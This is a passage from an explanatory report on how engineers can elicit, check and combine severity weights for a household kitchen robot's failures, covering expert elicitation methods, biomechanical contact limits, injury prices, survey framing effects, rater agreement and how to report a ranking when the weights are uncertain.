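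With these three outcomes, no set of answers that passes the consistency test can favour P. A consistency ratio of 0.1 or less keeps the weight of a bruise within a factor of 1.38 of the direct answer, which is at most 9, so the weight can't exceed about 12.4. To reach 18, an expert would have to answer 8 and 9 for the two smaller steps, which would give a consistency ratio of 0.48. The engineer would probably ask such an expert to reconsider, even though the scale is at fault.

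The limit of 0.1 has little justification. *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices* (2026) reports that Saaty first proposed it for the consistency index, without a theoretical basis, and later applied the same number to the consistency ratio. *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) also calls such thresholds arbitrary. *R&D evaluation methodology based on group-AHP with uncertainty* (2021) mentions another criticism, that the test can miss plain contradictions. For example, an expert might judge a broken cup to be twice as bad as a bump, but a stained tablecloth to be exactly as bad as each of them. These judgments can't all be true, yet their consistency ratio is only 0.05.

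A longer scale would help, but it would need its own inconsistency limit because, according to *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021), the average index for random answers depends on the largest value the scale allows. The simplest fix is to leave out any comparison the expert would put above 9. In the kitchen example, this leaves the two answers that imply 15 but nothing to check them against. Adding an intermediate outcome, such as a sprained finger between the cup and the bruise, would allow more comparisons within the scale and restore the check.

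With that precaution, the method suits a short list of outcomes and experts who can spare an hour. It has one advantage over the Bradley-Terry model, which is that experts state the ratios themselves, so nobody has to infer them from how often people agree. However, people may not be able to judge such ratios reliably.

### Group discussion in the Sheffield framework

Experts who give different numbers may have different information, or may have misunderstood the question. In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), the experts meet to find out which. Each expert first privately writes down an estimate with a range. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates and asks people to explain them. The group then agrees on a probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to the discussion.

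Suppose we ask experts how many scratched doors would be as bad as one bruised hand. One writes 8 and another writes 60. When they discuss their answers, they find that the first was picturing a faint bruise and the second a hand too sore to cook with. After settling on a bruise that hurts for a week, the group agrees on a median of 20, with a 50 per cent chance that the number lies between 12 and 35. A lognormal curve fitted to those figures gives about a 55 per cent chance that the number exceeds 18, so the group only slightly favours P.

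Averaging the two experts' estimates could not have revealed that they had different injuries in mind. But discussion also lets a senior or talkative person sway the others, so the experts write down their estimates beforehand. The final distribution can also hide a disagreement about values. If half the group still thinks the answer is 10 and the other half 40, a median of 20 represents nobody's opinion. Even an impartial observer who heard every argument might have no reason to pick a number between 10 and 40.

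The procedure needs a trained facilitator and often takes a day or more, so it makes sense only for a few weights that could change a decision. In the kitchen example, it would make sense for the ratio of a bruise's weight to a bump's, but not for the weight of a broken cup, since neither policy breaks any cups.

### Scoring experts on known answers

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, often called Cooke's method, gives more influence to experts who have done well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these seed questions, but the experts don't. For each one, an expert usually states a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for the true answer.

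The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers. An expert's calibration score is the p-value of a test of whether they do:

calibration = P(χ²₃ > 2N Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)).

N is the number of seed questions, sⱼ is the share of true answers that fell in range j, pⱼ is the share that should have, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. With ten seed questions, a careful expert whose four ranges contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers gets a calibration score of 0.68. An overconfident expert whose ranges contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores 0.002, because six of the ten answers fell outside the middle two ranges, which should have held nine.

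Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The method weights each expert's estimates of the unknown quantities by the product of this score and the calibration score. The calibration scores here differ by a factor of almost 400, far more than the information scores are likely to, so the overconfident expert has almost no influence.

Ten questions are few for such a drastic result. More questions would measure calibration better, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that the time needed to answer them is a major drawback. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) also points out that a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score if a single anomaly affects many answers at once. This could happen if all the questions about bruises used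 records from one hospital with unusual practices.

Some of the evidence for Cooke's method is also weaker than it looks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes studies that compared Cooke's weights with equal weights on the same seed questions used to set Cooke's weights, and measured success by Cooke's own formula. A fair comparison would test both sets of weights on new questions.

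For severity, the harder problem is finding suitable seed questions. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) asked experts to predict food prices and tested them on past price changes. Their predictions could eventually be checked against actual prices, but no later event will show whether a bruise is 23 times as bad as a scratched door. An engineer could ask how long bruises last or what hospitals charge for X-rays, but an expert who knows all of that may still give too much weight to furniture damage.

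The nearest thing to a true severity weight is the one a large group of people would give. An engineer could ask experts to predict the results of an existing survey and give more weight to those who come close. This favors experts who know public opinion, which may be what the engineer wants, but the outcome depends on which survey is used. Japanese and global disability weights for a lost toe differ by a factor of 13, so an expert who predicts one accurately could be far off on the other.

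Cooke's method is better suited to the factual part of a weight. Suppose a bruise has a weight of 20, and three experts estimate that a certain contact causes a bruise 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the time, respectively. The contact's weight is then 2, 6 or 12, depending on the expert. Where no injury data exist, it's worth finding out which expert is well calibrated.

### Contact limits and injury scales

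Measurements can replace some of these opinions. The current international standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025, contains force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, with separate limits for clamping a body part and for hitting one that can move away. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the limits came unchanged from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification that the standard absorbed. The table of limits is in an informative annex, but the main text refers to it, and integrators must now measure contact forces and pressures.

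ISO (2025) doesn't cover a household kitchen robot, because it excludes consumer products and service robots to which the public has access. The standard for service robots is ISO 13482. As of mid-2026, the final draft of a replacement for its 2014 edition was in the approval phase. The contact limits may change too, since DIN's *Collaborative Safety* page lists a project, begun in June 2025, for a new standard on biomechanical thresholds.

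The limits are based on when contact starts to hurt. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits*, measured this on 112 people at 28 places on the body. A device pressed on each place with slowly increasing force, or a pendulum struck it a little faster each time, until the person reported slight pain. Nobody was injured. The study's physicians ruled out testing the neck muscle as too dangerous, so the researchers estimated its limits by multiplying those for the temple by 1.2.

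Someone still has to decide how much pain is acceptable, and to whom. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* and *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* both use the 75th percentile of measured pain thresholds as the limit. At that force, about three-quarters of the people tested would feel pain. A 10th-percentile limit would protect most of them, but the robot would have to move more slowly. Behrens and colleagues also found that men and women have different thresholds in some body regions, so users of their model must choose both the percentile and the mix of men and women.

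Basing limits on pain is a choice about which harm to prevent. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that first causes pain, and they ask whether pain limits slow robots down too much. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes newer studies that measure both when pain starts and the most pain people can tolerate. Either pain onset or maximum tolerable pain could be a reasonable limit, but they would permit very different robots.

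None of these limits is a severity weight. The factor of three is a ratio of forces, so it does not mean that a bruise is three times as bad as slight pain. The measurements can help estimate how often a given contact causes pain or a bruise, but engineers should allow for large errors. When Behrens and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on 11 people with the same kind of equipment, they got a 90th-percentile pressure of 49 newtons per square centimetre for the abdomen, compared with 335 in the original.

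Injury scales such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which crash researchers use, grade the harm itself. The AIS runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), with a strong emphasis on the threat to life, and level 1 includes both bruises and some much worse injuries. The levels are ordinal, but hospitals still do arithmetic with them. The Injury Severity Score adds the squares of the worst levels in the three most badly injured parts of the body, so a single level-5 injury scores 25, as does a level-4 injury combined with a level-3 one. The score may help to predict deaths, but few household robot injuries are life-threatening, so it is of little use for weighting a kitchen robot's failures.

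### Prices

Money can put injuries and property damage on one scale with a true zero. Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025), in *CostNav*, used it to compare seven navigation programs for a sidewalk delivery robot. In their survey of robot safety, Li and colleagues criticise the usual collision rate for treating all collisions alike. *CostNav* instead gives each simulated contact a price. These are some of the prices before any adjustment:

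| Outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| Damaged mailbox | $50 |
| Broken building glass | $300 |
| Pedestrian incident, AIS level 0 (no injury) | $380 |
| AIS level 1 | $8,487 |
| AIS level 2 | $60,464 |
| AIS level 3 | $261,200 |

The injury prices come from American car crash data. For each contact with a pedestrian, Kim and colleagues use the change in speed to estimate the probability of each injury level, multiply each probability by the price of that injury level, and add up the results. They then scale the total down because the robot is much lighter than a car. With the masses they list, 50 kilograms for the robot and 4,536 for the reference vehicle, the factor is about 0.011.

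It makes sense that a light robot injures people less often. The total is the same whether the factor applies to the probability of an injury or to its price, but an engineer who wants severity weights needs to apply it to the probability. If it were applied to the price, a level-1 injury would cost about $94, less than a third as much as a broken window, even though the injury hurts just as much whatever caused it.

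The distinction determines whether P or Q is safer in the kitchen comparison. If a scratched door costs $50 to repair, the break-even price for a bruise is $900. At the full price of $8,487, a bruise is 170 times as bad as a scratch and P is safer, while at $94 it is less than twice as bad and Q is safer. The full price is probably too high for a bruise because it is an average over minor crash injuries, but the engineer only needs to know whether a bruise should cost more or less than $900.

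All seven programs lost money in the simulation, and Kim and colleagues point out that they would do so even if injuries cost nothing. The ranking is less robust. A program called Nav2 lost $37.34 per delivery when it used GPS to find the robot's position and $44.07 when it matched laser scans to a map. Without injury costs, the losses are $16.76 and $14.75, so the order reverses. The two versions tie when injuries cost about 23 per cent of the amount in the study. Crude assumptions about mass and injury could easily be wrong by that much.

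The program with the smallest loss, $15.75, barely moved and ran out of time on 91 per cent of its deliveries. A total that includes lost revenue and refunds is useful to a delivery company, but it doesn't rank robots by how much harm they do.

An engineer can look up repair bills and check experts' estimates against them. Pricing an injury requires more choices. Medical bills and lost wages are easy to count, but pain is included only if someone decides what it is worth. If lost wages are included, bruising a surgeon's hand costs more than bruising a pensioner's, even if both hurt for a week. An engineer who doesn't want the robot to be more careful around surgeons has to use the same price for everyone, which is also a value judgment.

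## Checking consistency, framing effects and disagreement

Two engineers can use the same method and get different weights, because the answers depend on who the judges are and on the wording, order and numbers in the questions. An engineer can measure these effects by adding a few questions to the same survey. Most of the evidence comes from judgments about patients, money, noise and crimes, and none of the experiments in this section used robot failures. They can help an engineer choose which checks to run, but they don't show how large the effects would be for a robot in a kitchen.

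### Asking the same question twice

The simplest check is to repeat a question later in the survey with the two outcomes in reverse order. Haagsma and Charalampous repeated each person's second question as the fifteenth, in the original order for about half the people and reversed for the rest. People chose the same health state 74.1 per cent of the time in the original order and 72.7 per cent in the reversed one. The order therefore made little difference, but about a quarter of people changed their answer. Agreement of 74 per cent could arise if everyone picked their preferred answer about 85 per cent of the time, or if half the people were perfectly consistent and the other half answered at random.

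More repeats help separate these cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, people answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout changed to make the repeats less noticeable.

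Fifty-two people gave enough answers to analyse. On three easy pairs, they chose their usual patient, meaning the one they picked more often in that pair, about 99 per cent of the time. On three hard pairs, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer on any repeated pair. Someone who chose by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59 per cent on this measure rather than 50, because whichever patient came up more often would count as their usual one.

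Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On all three hard pairs, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. Answers also changed more often when the two patients were close in a person's own priorities. This makes weights harder to set, because close calls best locate a break-even ratio.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions of kidney questions, and these people changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions. If the people who stayed were more careful than average, the rate in an ordinary survey would be higher.

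Suppose 60 per cent of kitchen judges really think that one bruise is worse than 18 scratched doors, and every judge gives the opposite answer 13 per cent of the time. The expected share choosing the bruise is 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.13, or about 57 per cent. With 100 judges, the 95 per cent interval around 57 runs from 47 to 66 per cent, so the survey no longer shows a clear majority. Random reversals move the expected share towards 50 per cent but not past it, so more judges would solve this problem.

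Some changes in people's answers aren't random. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, to see which facts about the patients mattered to them. The most consistent people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better, or they may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers better. The least consistent people changed how much importance they gave to different facts, and in most tests a model trained on one session predicted their later answers less and less accurately.

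Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show why somebody changed their answer. The pattern of choices gives a hint. A judge who picks the bruise throughout the first week and the scratches throughout the second has probably changed their mind, while one who alternates is probably unsure. When a judge answers a repeated question differently, it is easier to show them both answers in the survey and ask which one they stand by and why.

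### Circular answers

Judges can also contradict themselves without seeing any question twice. Suppose a judge says that a bruised hand is worse than a revealed secret, a revealed secret is worse than a broken cup, and a broken cup is worse than a bruised hand. These answers form a circular triad, and no set of severity weights can fit all three.

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out in 1940 how to count circular triads without inspecting every group of three. The judge must compare every pair of n outcomes. If aᵢ is the number of times the judge calls outcome i the worse of the two, the number of circular triads is

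d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½ Σ aᵢ².

Suppose the judge above also compares a bumped cupboard and a broken wrist with everything else, and makes no other contradictory choices:

| Outcome | Times judged worse (a) | a² |
|---|---|---|
| Broken wrist | 4 | 16 |
| Bruised hand | 2 | 4 |
| Revealed secret | 2 | 4 |
| Broken cup | 2 | 4 |
| Bumped cupboard | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 28, so the number of circular triads is d = 5 × 4 × 9/12 − 14 = 1. The maximum possible number is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even, which gives 5 here. Kendall's coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the ratio of d to this maximum, so this judge's coefficient is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

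Five outcomes are too few to catch somebody who is guessing. Random answers produce 2.5 circular triads on average, but they produce one or none in 23 per cent of cases and none in 12 per cent. With seven outcomes and 21 comparisons, the chance of producing none falls to about 0.24 per cent, so a judge without circular triads is almost certainly not guessing. The consistency ratio provides a similar check for experts who state ratios.

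Even a careful judge can produce a circular triad, either because the three outcomes are about equally bad or because the judge thinks about pain in one comparison, money in another and privacy in the third. If many judges produce the same cycle in the same direction, then probably either the descriptions are flawed or one number per outcome can't represent how people compare the outcomes.

Circular preferences should be counted within each judge's own answers, because the pooled answers can be circular even when every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank the outcomes, from worst to least bad, as bruise, secret, cup. Another third rank them secret, cup, bruise, and the rest rank them cup, bruise, secret. Two-thirds of the judges then rate the bruise worse than the secret, two-thirds rate the secret worse than the cup, and two-thirds rate the cup worse than the bruise. The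 Bradley-Terry model would give all three outcomes the same score, although every judge ranks them in a clear order.

### Numbers that judges see beforehand

An anchoring effect is a pull towards a number or example that a judge saw before answering. It is unrelated to anchor outcomes, which fix the zero and unit of a scale. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

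The next experiment is closer to severity, because participants put a price on something unpleasant. The researchers played an annoying 30-second sound to 132 people, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths. The average was 40 cents among those first asked about 10 cents and 60 cents among those first asked about 50 cents. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds of pricing and hearing the sounds.

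In the kitchen example, a low number might lead judges to say that a bruise is as bad as 15 scratches. A shift of 50 per cent would raise that answer to 22.5 and change the safer policy from Q to P.

The anchor didn't affect every judgment. The ratio between a person's prices for short and long sounds was about the same whichever number the person had seen. In a later experiment, the anchor changed the prices but not where people ranked the sound by annoyance among events such as missing a bus or having a blood test. This suggests that anchors have little effect on how people rank failures by severity, or on the ratio between a day-long bruise and a week-long one. Anchors are more likely to distort how many scratches people treat as equal to a bruise, because the scratches play the same role as money did in these experiments.

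In another of the experiments, 53 students bid against each other in groups for the chance to earn money by listening to the sounds. Bids within each group moved closer together, but for a 60-second sound they averaged 67 cents after a low anchor and $2.11 after a high one. Experts who agree after a discussion may therefore have settled on a number that somebody mentioned at the start. In the last pricing experiment, 44 people saw three anchors in turn, and the first still affected their prices for the third sound. Showing judges a more sensible number later may not undo the effect of the first one.

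Other researchers have found smaller effects. A replication of the sound experiment, described on the research methods blog Data Colada, found about half the original effect. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies in *Anchoring in Economics* and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the stated value, so the anchor accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.42 for anchors that seemed relevant to the item and 0.21 for openly random ones. A number in a question about robot failures will nearly always seem relevant, because judges will assume the engineer chose it for a reason.

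To test for anchoring, the engineer can ask half the judges whether one bruise is worse than 5 scratched doors and the other half whether it is worse than 100. Each judge then says how many scratched doors would be as bad as one bruise. If the two halves have medians of 12 and 30, the engineer cannot use the answers to choose between P and Q, because the break-even ratio of 18 lies between the two medians.

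### The other failures on the list

A rating also depends on what else the judge is rating. The psychologist Allen Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes this with a formula:

J = wR + (1 − w)F.

J is the judgment on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items on the list, and F is its rank among all the items, also from 0 to 1. The weight given to position rather than rank is w.

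In a 1968 experiment, people turned over cards to win small sums and rated how satisfying each win was, from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly amounts near the top of that range. The other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly amounts near the bottom. Both groups won an average of 14 cents per turn, but the first group rated their wins 4.5 on average and the second 3.4. With w at 0.5, the formula predicts 4.5 and 3.5.

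Suppose a judge rating a kitchen robot's failures privately considers a broken cup 3 times as bad as a bump, a bruise 20 times as bad and a broken wrist 400 times as bad. The table shows the ratings the formula predicts on a scale from 1 to 7, again with w at 0.5.

| Outcome | List without the wrist | List with the wrist |
|---|---|---|
| Bump | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Broken cup | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Bruise | 7.0 | 3.1 |
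| Broken wrist | – | 7.0 |

Adding one serious injury to the list cuts the rating of a bruise by more than half, although the judge's opinion of bruises hasn't changed. Anyone who used the ratings as weights would think bruises had become much less serious. The formula depends on ranks as well as on the extremes, so adding milder injuries also changes the ratings. On the shorter list, adding three injuries worse than a broken cup but milder than the bruise would lower the cup's rating from 2.8 to 1.9.

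Judgments of crimes show a similar effect. *Sentencing, severity, and social norms* reports that people judged the severity of their own illegal downloading by how they thought it compared with other people's, not by how much they downloaded. On average, they believed that 84 per cent of people downloaded more than they did.

The other outcomes on the list should influence pairwise comparisons less, because each question shows only two outcomes, but judges may remember earlier ones. To test for this influence, the engineer can give half the judges a list that includes severe injuries and the other half a list without them, then compare their answers to the questions both halves saw. Judges who rate outcomes on a numbered scale should at least see the whole list before they start.

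### Quantity, order and response format

A weighted sum treats six times as much harm as six times as bad, but people's answers usually rise much more slowly. In the sound experiment, the average price was 28 cents for 10 seconds and 66 cents for 60 seconds, an increase of only about 2.4 times. The gap is large, though some of it may be an artefact because the payments on offer never went above a dollar.

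The order of the questions changed the ratio too. When Ariely and colleagues repeated the experiment with sounds ten times as long, people who priced them from shortest to longest asked for 1.9 times as much for the longest as for the shortest, while people who started with the longest asked for 2.6 times as much. The first price seems to have anchored the rest.

Moral judgments can show the opposite pattern. *Reluctance to Downplay Harm* (Geiser, 2022) reports four experiments in which 2,931 people compared a greater wrong with a lesser one, such as harming three people and harming two. They condemned the two more similarly when they judged the greater wrong first. Their judgments also depended on whether the question asked about "more wrong" or "less wrong". Geiser explains the order effect by proposing that people readily condemn a worse act more but don't like to condemn a lesser act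 less, since that might seem to excuse it. For the same reason, a judge who has just rated a broken wrist may be reluctant to give a bruise a low number.

Each kitchen judge should therefore answer the main question with at least two quantities. Anyone who says that one bruise is worse than 40 scratched doors but not worse than 10 has contradicted themselves. Across judges, the share who call the bruise worse should also fall as the number of doors rises, as with the earlier trade-off question. Repeating questions or counting circular triads would not reveal that a judge is ignoring quantities, because that judge can still be perfectly consistent.

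Response format is the last thing to vary. Birnbaum (1972) scaled 16 immoral acts using average ratings on a nine-point scale and using Thurstone's method, and the two methods gave different gaps between acts. Format may also affect anchoring. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports that anchoring effects vanished in two studies that used a visual scale or a choice between two options. Those formats also let people answer faster, so speed could be the reason.

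In the kitchen example, some judges could choose whether one bruise or 18 scratched doors is worse, while others state how many scratched doors would be as bad as one bruise. If 60 per cent of the first group call the bruise worse, about 60 per cent of the second group should give a number above 18. When the two formats disagree, I would trust the choice more for P and Q because it directly tests the break-even ratio, but either could be wrong.

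### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges can agree often without sharing an opinion. Suppose a survey always lists the injury first and the property damage second, and two judges each pick the first option 90 per cent of the time. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent of the questions, even if their choices were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

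A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the judges agree on 86 per cent of the questions and chance agreement is 82 per cent, kappa is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. If the survey had shuffled the options so that each judge picked the first one half the time, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and the same 86 per cent would give a kappa of 0.72.

Measured consistency also depends on how the answers are coded. In the Dutch survey, kappa was 0.48 for questions repeated in the same order and −0.45 for questions repeated in reverse order. The second value is negative because the calculation compared the positions of the chosen answers, and a person who chooses the same health state after the order is reversed has to pick the other position. If the answers were coded by health state, the second kappa would be about 0.45.

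Alpha is a similar measure that works for many judges. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.24 for a set of AI safety ratings with about 123 ratings per item, 0.27 for ratings of toxic comments and 0.44 for ratings of politeness. Agreement on safety was low even for a subjective question. These were ratings of text, and judges may agree more easily on how bad a bruised hand is. In the driving data, judges were nearly unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on others.

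Low agreement can also come from how people use a scale. One judge might use only 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and another only 0 and 4, even though both rank the failures in the same order. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) separates these habits from a judge's response to severity. It checks whether items that a judge scores higher are more likely to be violations, and whether the judge tends to score violations above other items.

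Both checks need a reference for what counts as a violation. Mishra and colleagues use either trained raters who follow written guidelines or the rest of the crowd. A judge with consistent but unusual opinions can score badly against either. An engineer who removed every low-scoring judge could therefore remove judges with minority views and then report excellent agreement among the rest.

### Random error or lasting camps

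Alpha doesn't distinguish judges who are unsure from judges who firmly disagree. To tell them apart, the engineer can compare how often judges contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other, as Saravanan and colleagues do.

The kidney study allows a rough version of this comparison. Boerstler and colleagues trained models on people's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4 per cent, so people apparently agreed with themselves only slightly more than with other people. Imperfect models are part of the reason, since even models of an invented judge who followed fixed rules agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time. The models of different people also had up to ten times as much training data, which probably made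 people look more alike than they are.

Comparing judges' answers to different questions can also reveal camps. Suppose 40 per cent of judges call one bruise worse than 18 scratched doors, and 40 per cent call one sprained finger worse than 60 broken cups. If the judges were only making independent errors, about 16 per cent would choose the injury both times and 36 per cent the property damage both times. If one camp cared more about injuries and the other more about property, those shares would be closer to 40 and 60 per cent. The options should appear in random order, because judges who always pick the first one would otherwise look like a camp.

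Age, gender and country, which surveys usually collect, may be poor ways to identify groups of people who judge alike. In the 2025 comparison of datasets, demographic details predicted toxicity ratings fairly well but safety ratings only weakly. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that a person's moral values and rating habits predict safety labels better than broad demographic groups do, though they cost more to collect. In its own analysis, culture mattered even in general safety datasets not designed to bring out cultural differences.

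Groups can also appear to follow different rules while reaching the same answers. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares models trained on the majority vote within each demographic group to find rules that only one group seemed to follow. These rules applied more often to items on which the groups disagreed. But some were just different ways of reaching the same verdict, and the researchers don't claim that demographic identity caused any of the differences. For the kitchen, it is probably more useful to group judges by their answers first, then check whether the groups differ in age, country or whether they own the cupboards.

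### One set of answers, four averages

Suppose the repeated questions reveal two stable camps. Sixty per cent of the judges say that a bruise is 5 times as bad as a bump, and 40 per cent say that it is 100 times as bad. The engineer can combine these answers in several ways:

| Way of combining the answers | Bruise relative to a bump | Total cost of P | Total cost of Q | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
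| Median | 5 | 38 | 12 | Q |
| Arithmetic mean with a bruise fixed at 1 | 8.1 | 38 | 18.1 | Q |
| Geometric mean | 16.6 | 38 | 35.1 | Q |
| Arithmetic mean with a bump fixed at 1 | 43 | 38 | 88 | P |

The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't depend on how far away the minority is. The geometric mean averages the logarithms. Here, 0.6 × ln 5 + 0.4 × ln 100 is about 2.81, and e^2.81 is about 16.6. The arithmetic mean is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 100 = 43.

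The arithmetic mean also depends on which outcome has a fixed weight. If every judge gives a bruise a weight of 1, the two camps give a bump weights of 0.2 and 0.01. Averaged over all judges, the bump's weight is 0.124, which makes a bruise only about 8 times as bad as a bump. The arithmetic mean gives more influence to the camp that assigns the larger weight to whichever outcome isn't fixed. The geometric mean makes a bruise 16.6 times as bad as a bump whichever outcome is fixed, which is a good reason to prefer it for ratios.

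The geometric mean is only just below the break-even ratio. If 43 per cent of the judges were in the high camp instead of 40, it would be 18.1 and would favour policy P. The median would favour P only if a majority were in the high camp, while the arithmetic mean, with the severity of a bump fixed at 1, would do so with only 14 per cent. The engineer should choose the averaging rule before seeing the judges' answers, because afterwards it is easy to find a defensible average that supports either policy.

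### What to do with lasting disagreement

Averaging gives every judge some influence over the single policy that the kitchen robot needs, and it reduces random error, which tends to cancel out. But when the judges form two groups with stable, different views, their disagreement isn't random error, and the average of 16.6 is an answer that no judge gave. Boerstler and colleagues add that pooling can dilute minority opinions and hide how uncertain a narrow majority is. For one pair of kidney patients, 52.9 per cent of all answers favoured the same patient, while individuals changed their answers about 14 per cent of the time.

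Researchers who study AI safety ratings increasingly keep different groups' ratings separate. *PluriHarms* (2026) describes a shift from treating disagreement as noise to treating it as a reflection of people's differing values. Separate weights can reveal options that an average would hide. For example, a third policy with ten bumps and no bruises would have a total severity of 10 under either camp's weights. Both camps would prefer it, because P totals 38 for both, and Q totals 12 for the low camp and 202 for the high camp.

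The objection to separate weights is that somebody has to choose the groups, and each group needs enough judges. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark for several languages and cultures, had four annotators in each of its three Indian language groups, which is too few to tell a group's opinion from its members' individual views. Its annotators also judged severity within their assigned cultural context, so a 3 from one group may not equal a 3 from another. When groups disagree about P and Q, separate weights describe the disagreement but don't resolve it. Letting each household use its own weights would resolve it for the owner, but the person with the bruised hand may be a visitor who didn't choose those weights.

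An owner who gives a bruise a low weight is accepting a risk on somebody else's behalf, which is the best argument for giving more say to the people who would be hurt. The kidney researchers make the related point that a judge may not care which of two patients gets the kidney, even though the patients do. If all the judges in the high camp were visitors and each counted twice, the geometric mean would rise from 16.6 to 27.7, and P would be the safer policy.

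But the owner is affected too, since somebody must pay for the scratched doors. People may also judge differently when their own conduct or property is involved, as the downloaders in *Sentencing, severity, and social norms* may have done. The argument also doesn't explain why a visitor's judgment should count twice rather than three times. Giving visitors more weight can be fair, but it replaces a disagreement about bruises with one about how much influence each group should have, which people outside the engineering team should help to settle.

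The remaining option is to leave some pairs of policies unranked. If informed judges still disagree after the engineer has checked for errors and misunderstandings, a single ratio would hide their disagreement. Even with P and Q unranked, other pairs can still be ranked. For example, a policy with six bumps and one bruise would count as safer than Q, because it has four more bumps and one fewer bruise, and both camps think that a bruise is worse than four bumps. Only pairs with a break-even ratio between 5 and 100 stay unranked.

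Critics can answer that the engineer still has to install some policy, so the one already in the robot stays by default. Two extreme judges can also stretch the range. If one says that a bruise is no worse than a bump and the other says that it is a million times worse, almost every useful comparison would be left unranked. The engineer could count only views held by a minimum share of the judges, such as 10 per cent, but then the engineer's choice of cut-off would determine which opinions can block a ranking.

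## Reporting a score whose weights are uncertain

The methods described so far gave the kitchen engineer ratios of bruise to bump severity from 4 to 43. Policy Q is safer at the low end of that range and policy P at the high end, so publishing a single ratio and the total computed from it would hide the main result. Readers also need the raw counts, the ratio at which the ranking reverses, and some idea of how likely it is that a different ratio or another test would reverse the ranking.

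### The ranking across the range

The counts come first because they don't depend on anybody's judgment of severity: 38 bumps and no bruises for P, and 2 of each for Q. They also give the break-even ratio of 18. The engineer can then recompute the totals for every ratio that seems defensible:

| Source of the ratio | Bruise relative to a bump | Total cost of Q (P = 38) | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
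| Bradley-Terry scores plus 1 | 4 | 10 | Q |
| Expert ratios on a scale from 1 to 9 | 10.7 | 23.4 | Q |
| Comparisons of whole rollouts | 13.6 | 29.2 | Q |
| Geometric mean of two camps | 16.6 | 35.1 | Q |
| Exponentiated Bradley-Terry scores | 19.5 | 41 | P |
| Median from a group discussion | 20 | 42 | P |
| Trade-off question | 23 | 48 | P |
| Arithmetic mean of the same two camps | 43 | 88 | P |

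Four of the eight ratios favour each policy. That doesn't give P a 50 per cent chance of being safer, because the methods aren't a random sample and some of them use the same answers.

The probability that P is safer depends on how the ratio is assumed to be distributed over its range. It is 64 per cent if every ratio from 4 to 43 is equally likely, but 37 per cent if the logarithm of the ratio is spread evenly instead. Spreading the logarithm evenly is the better default, for the same reason that the geometric mean suits ratios. A probability distribution from an expert panel would be better still, if the engineer has one.

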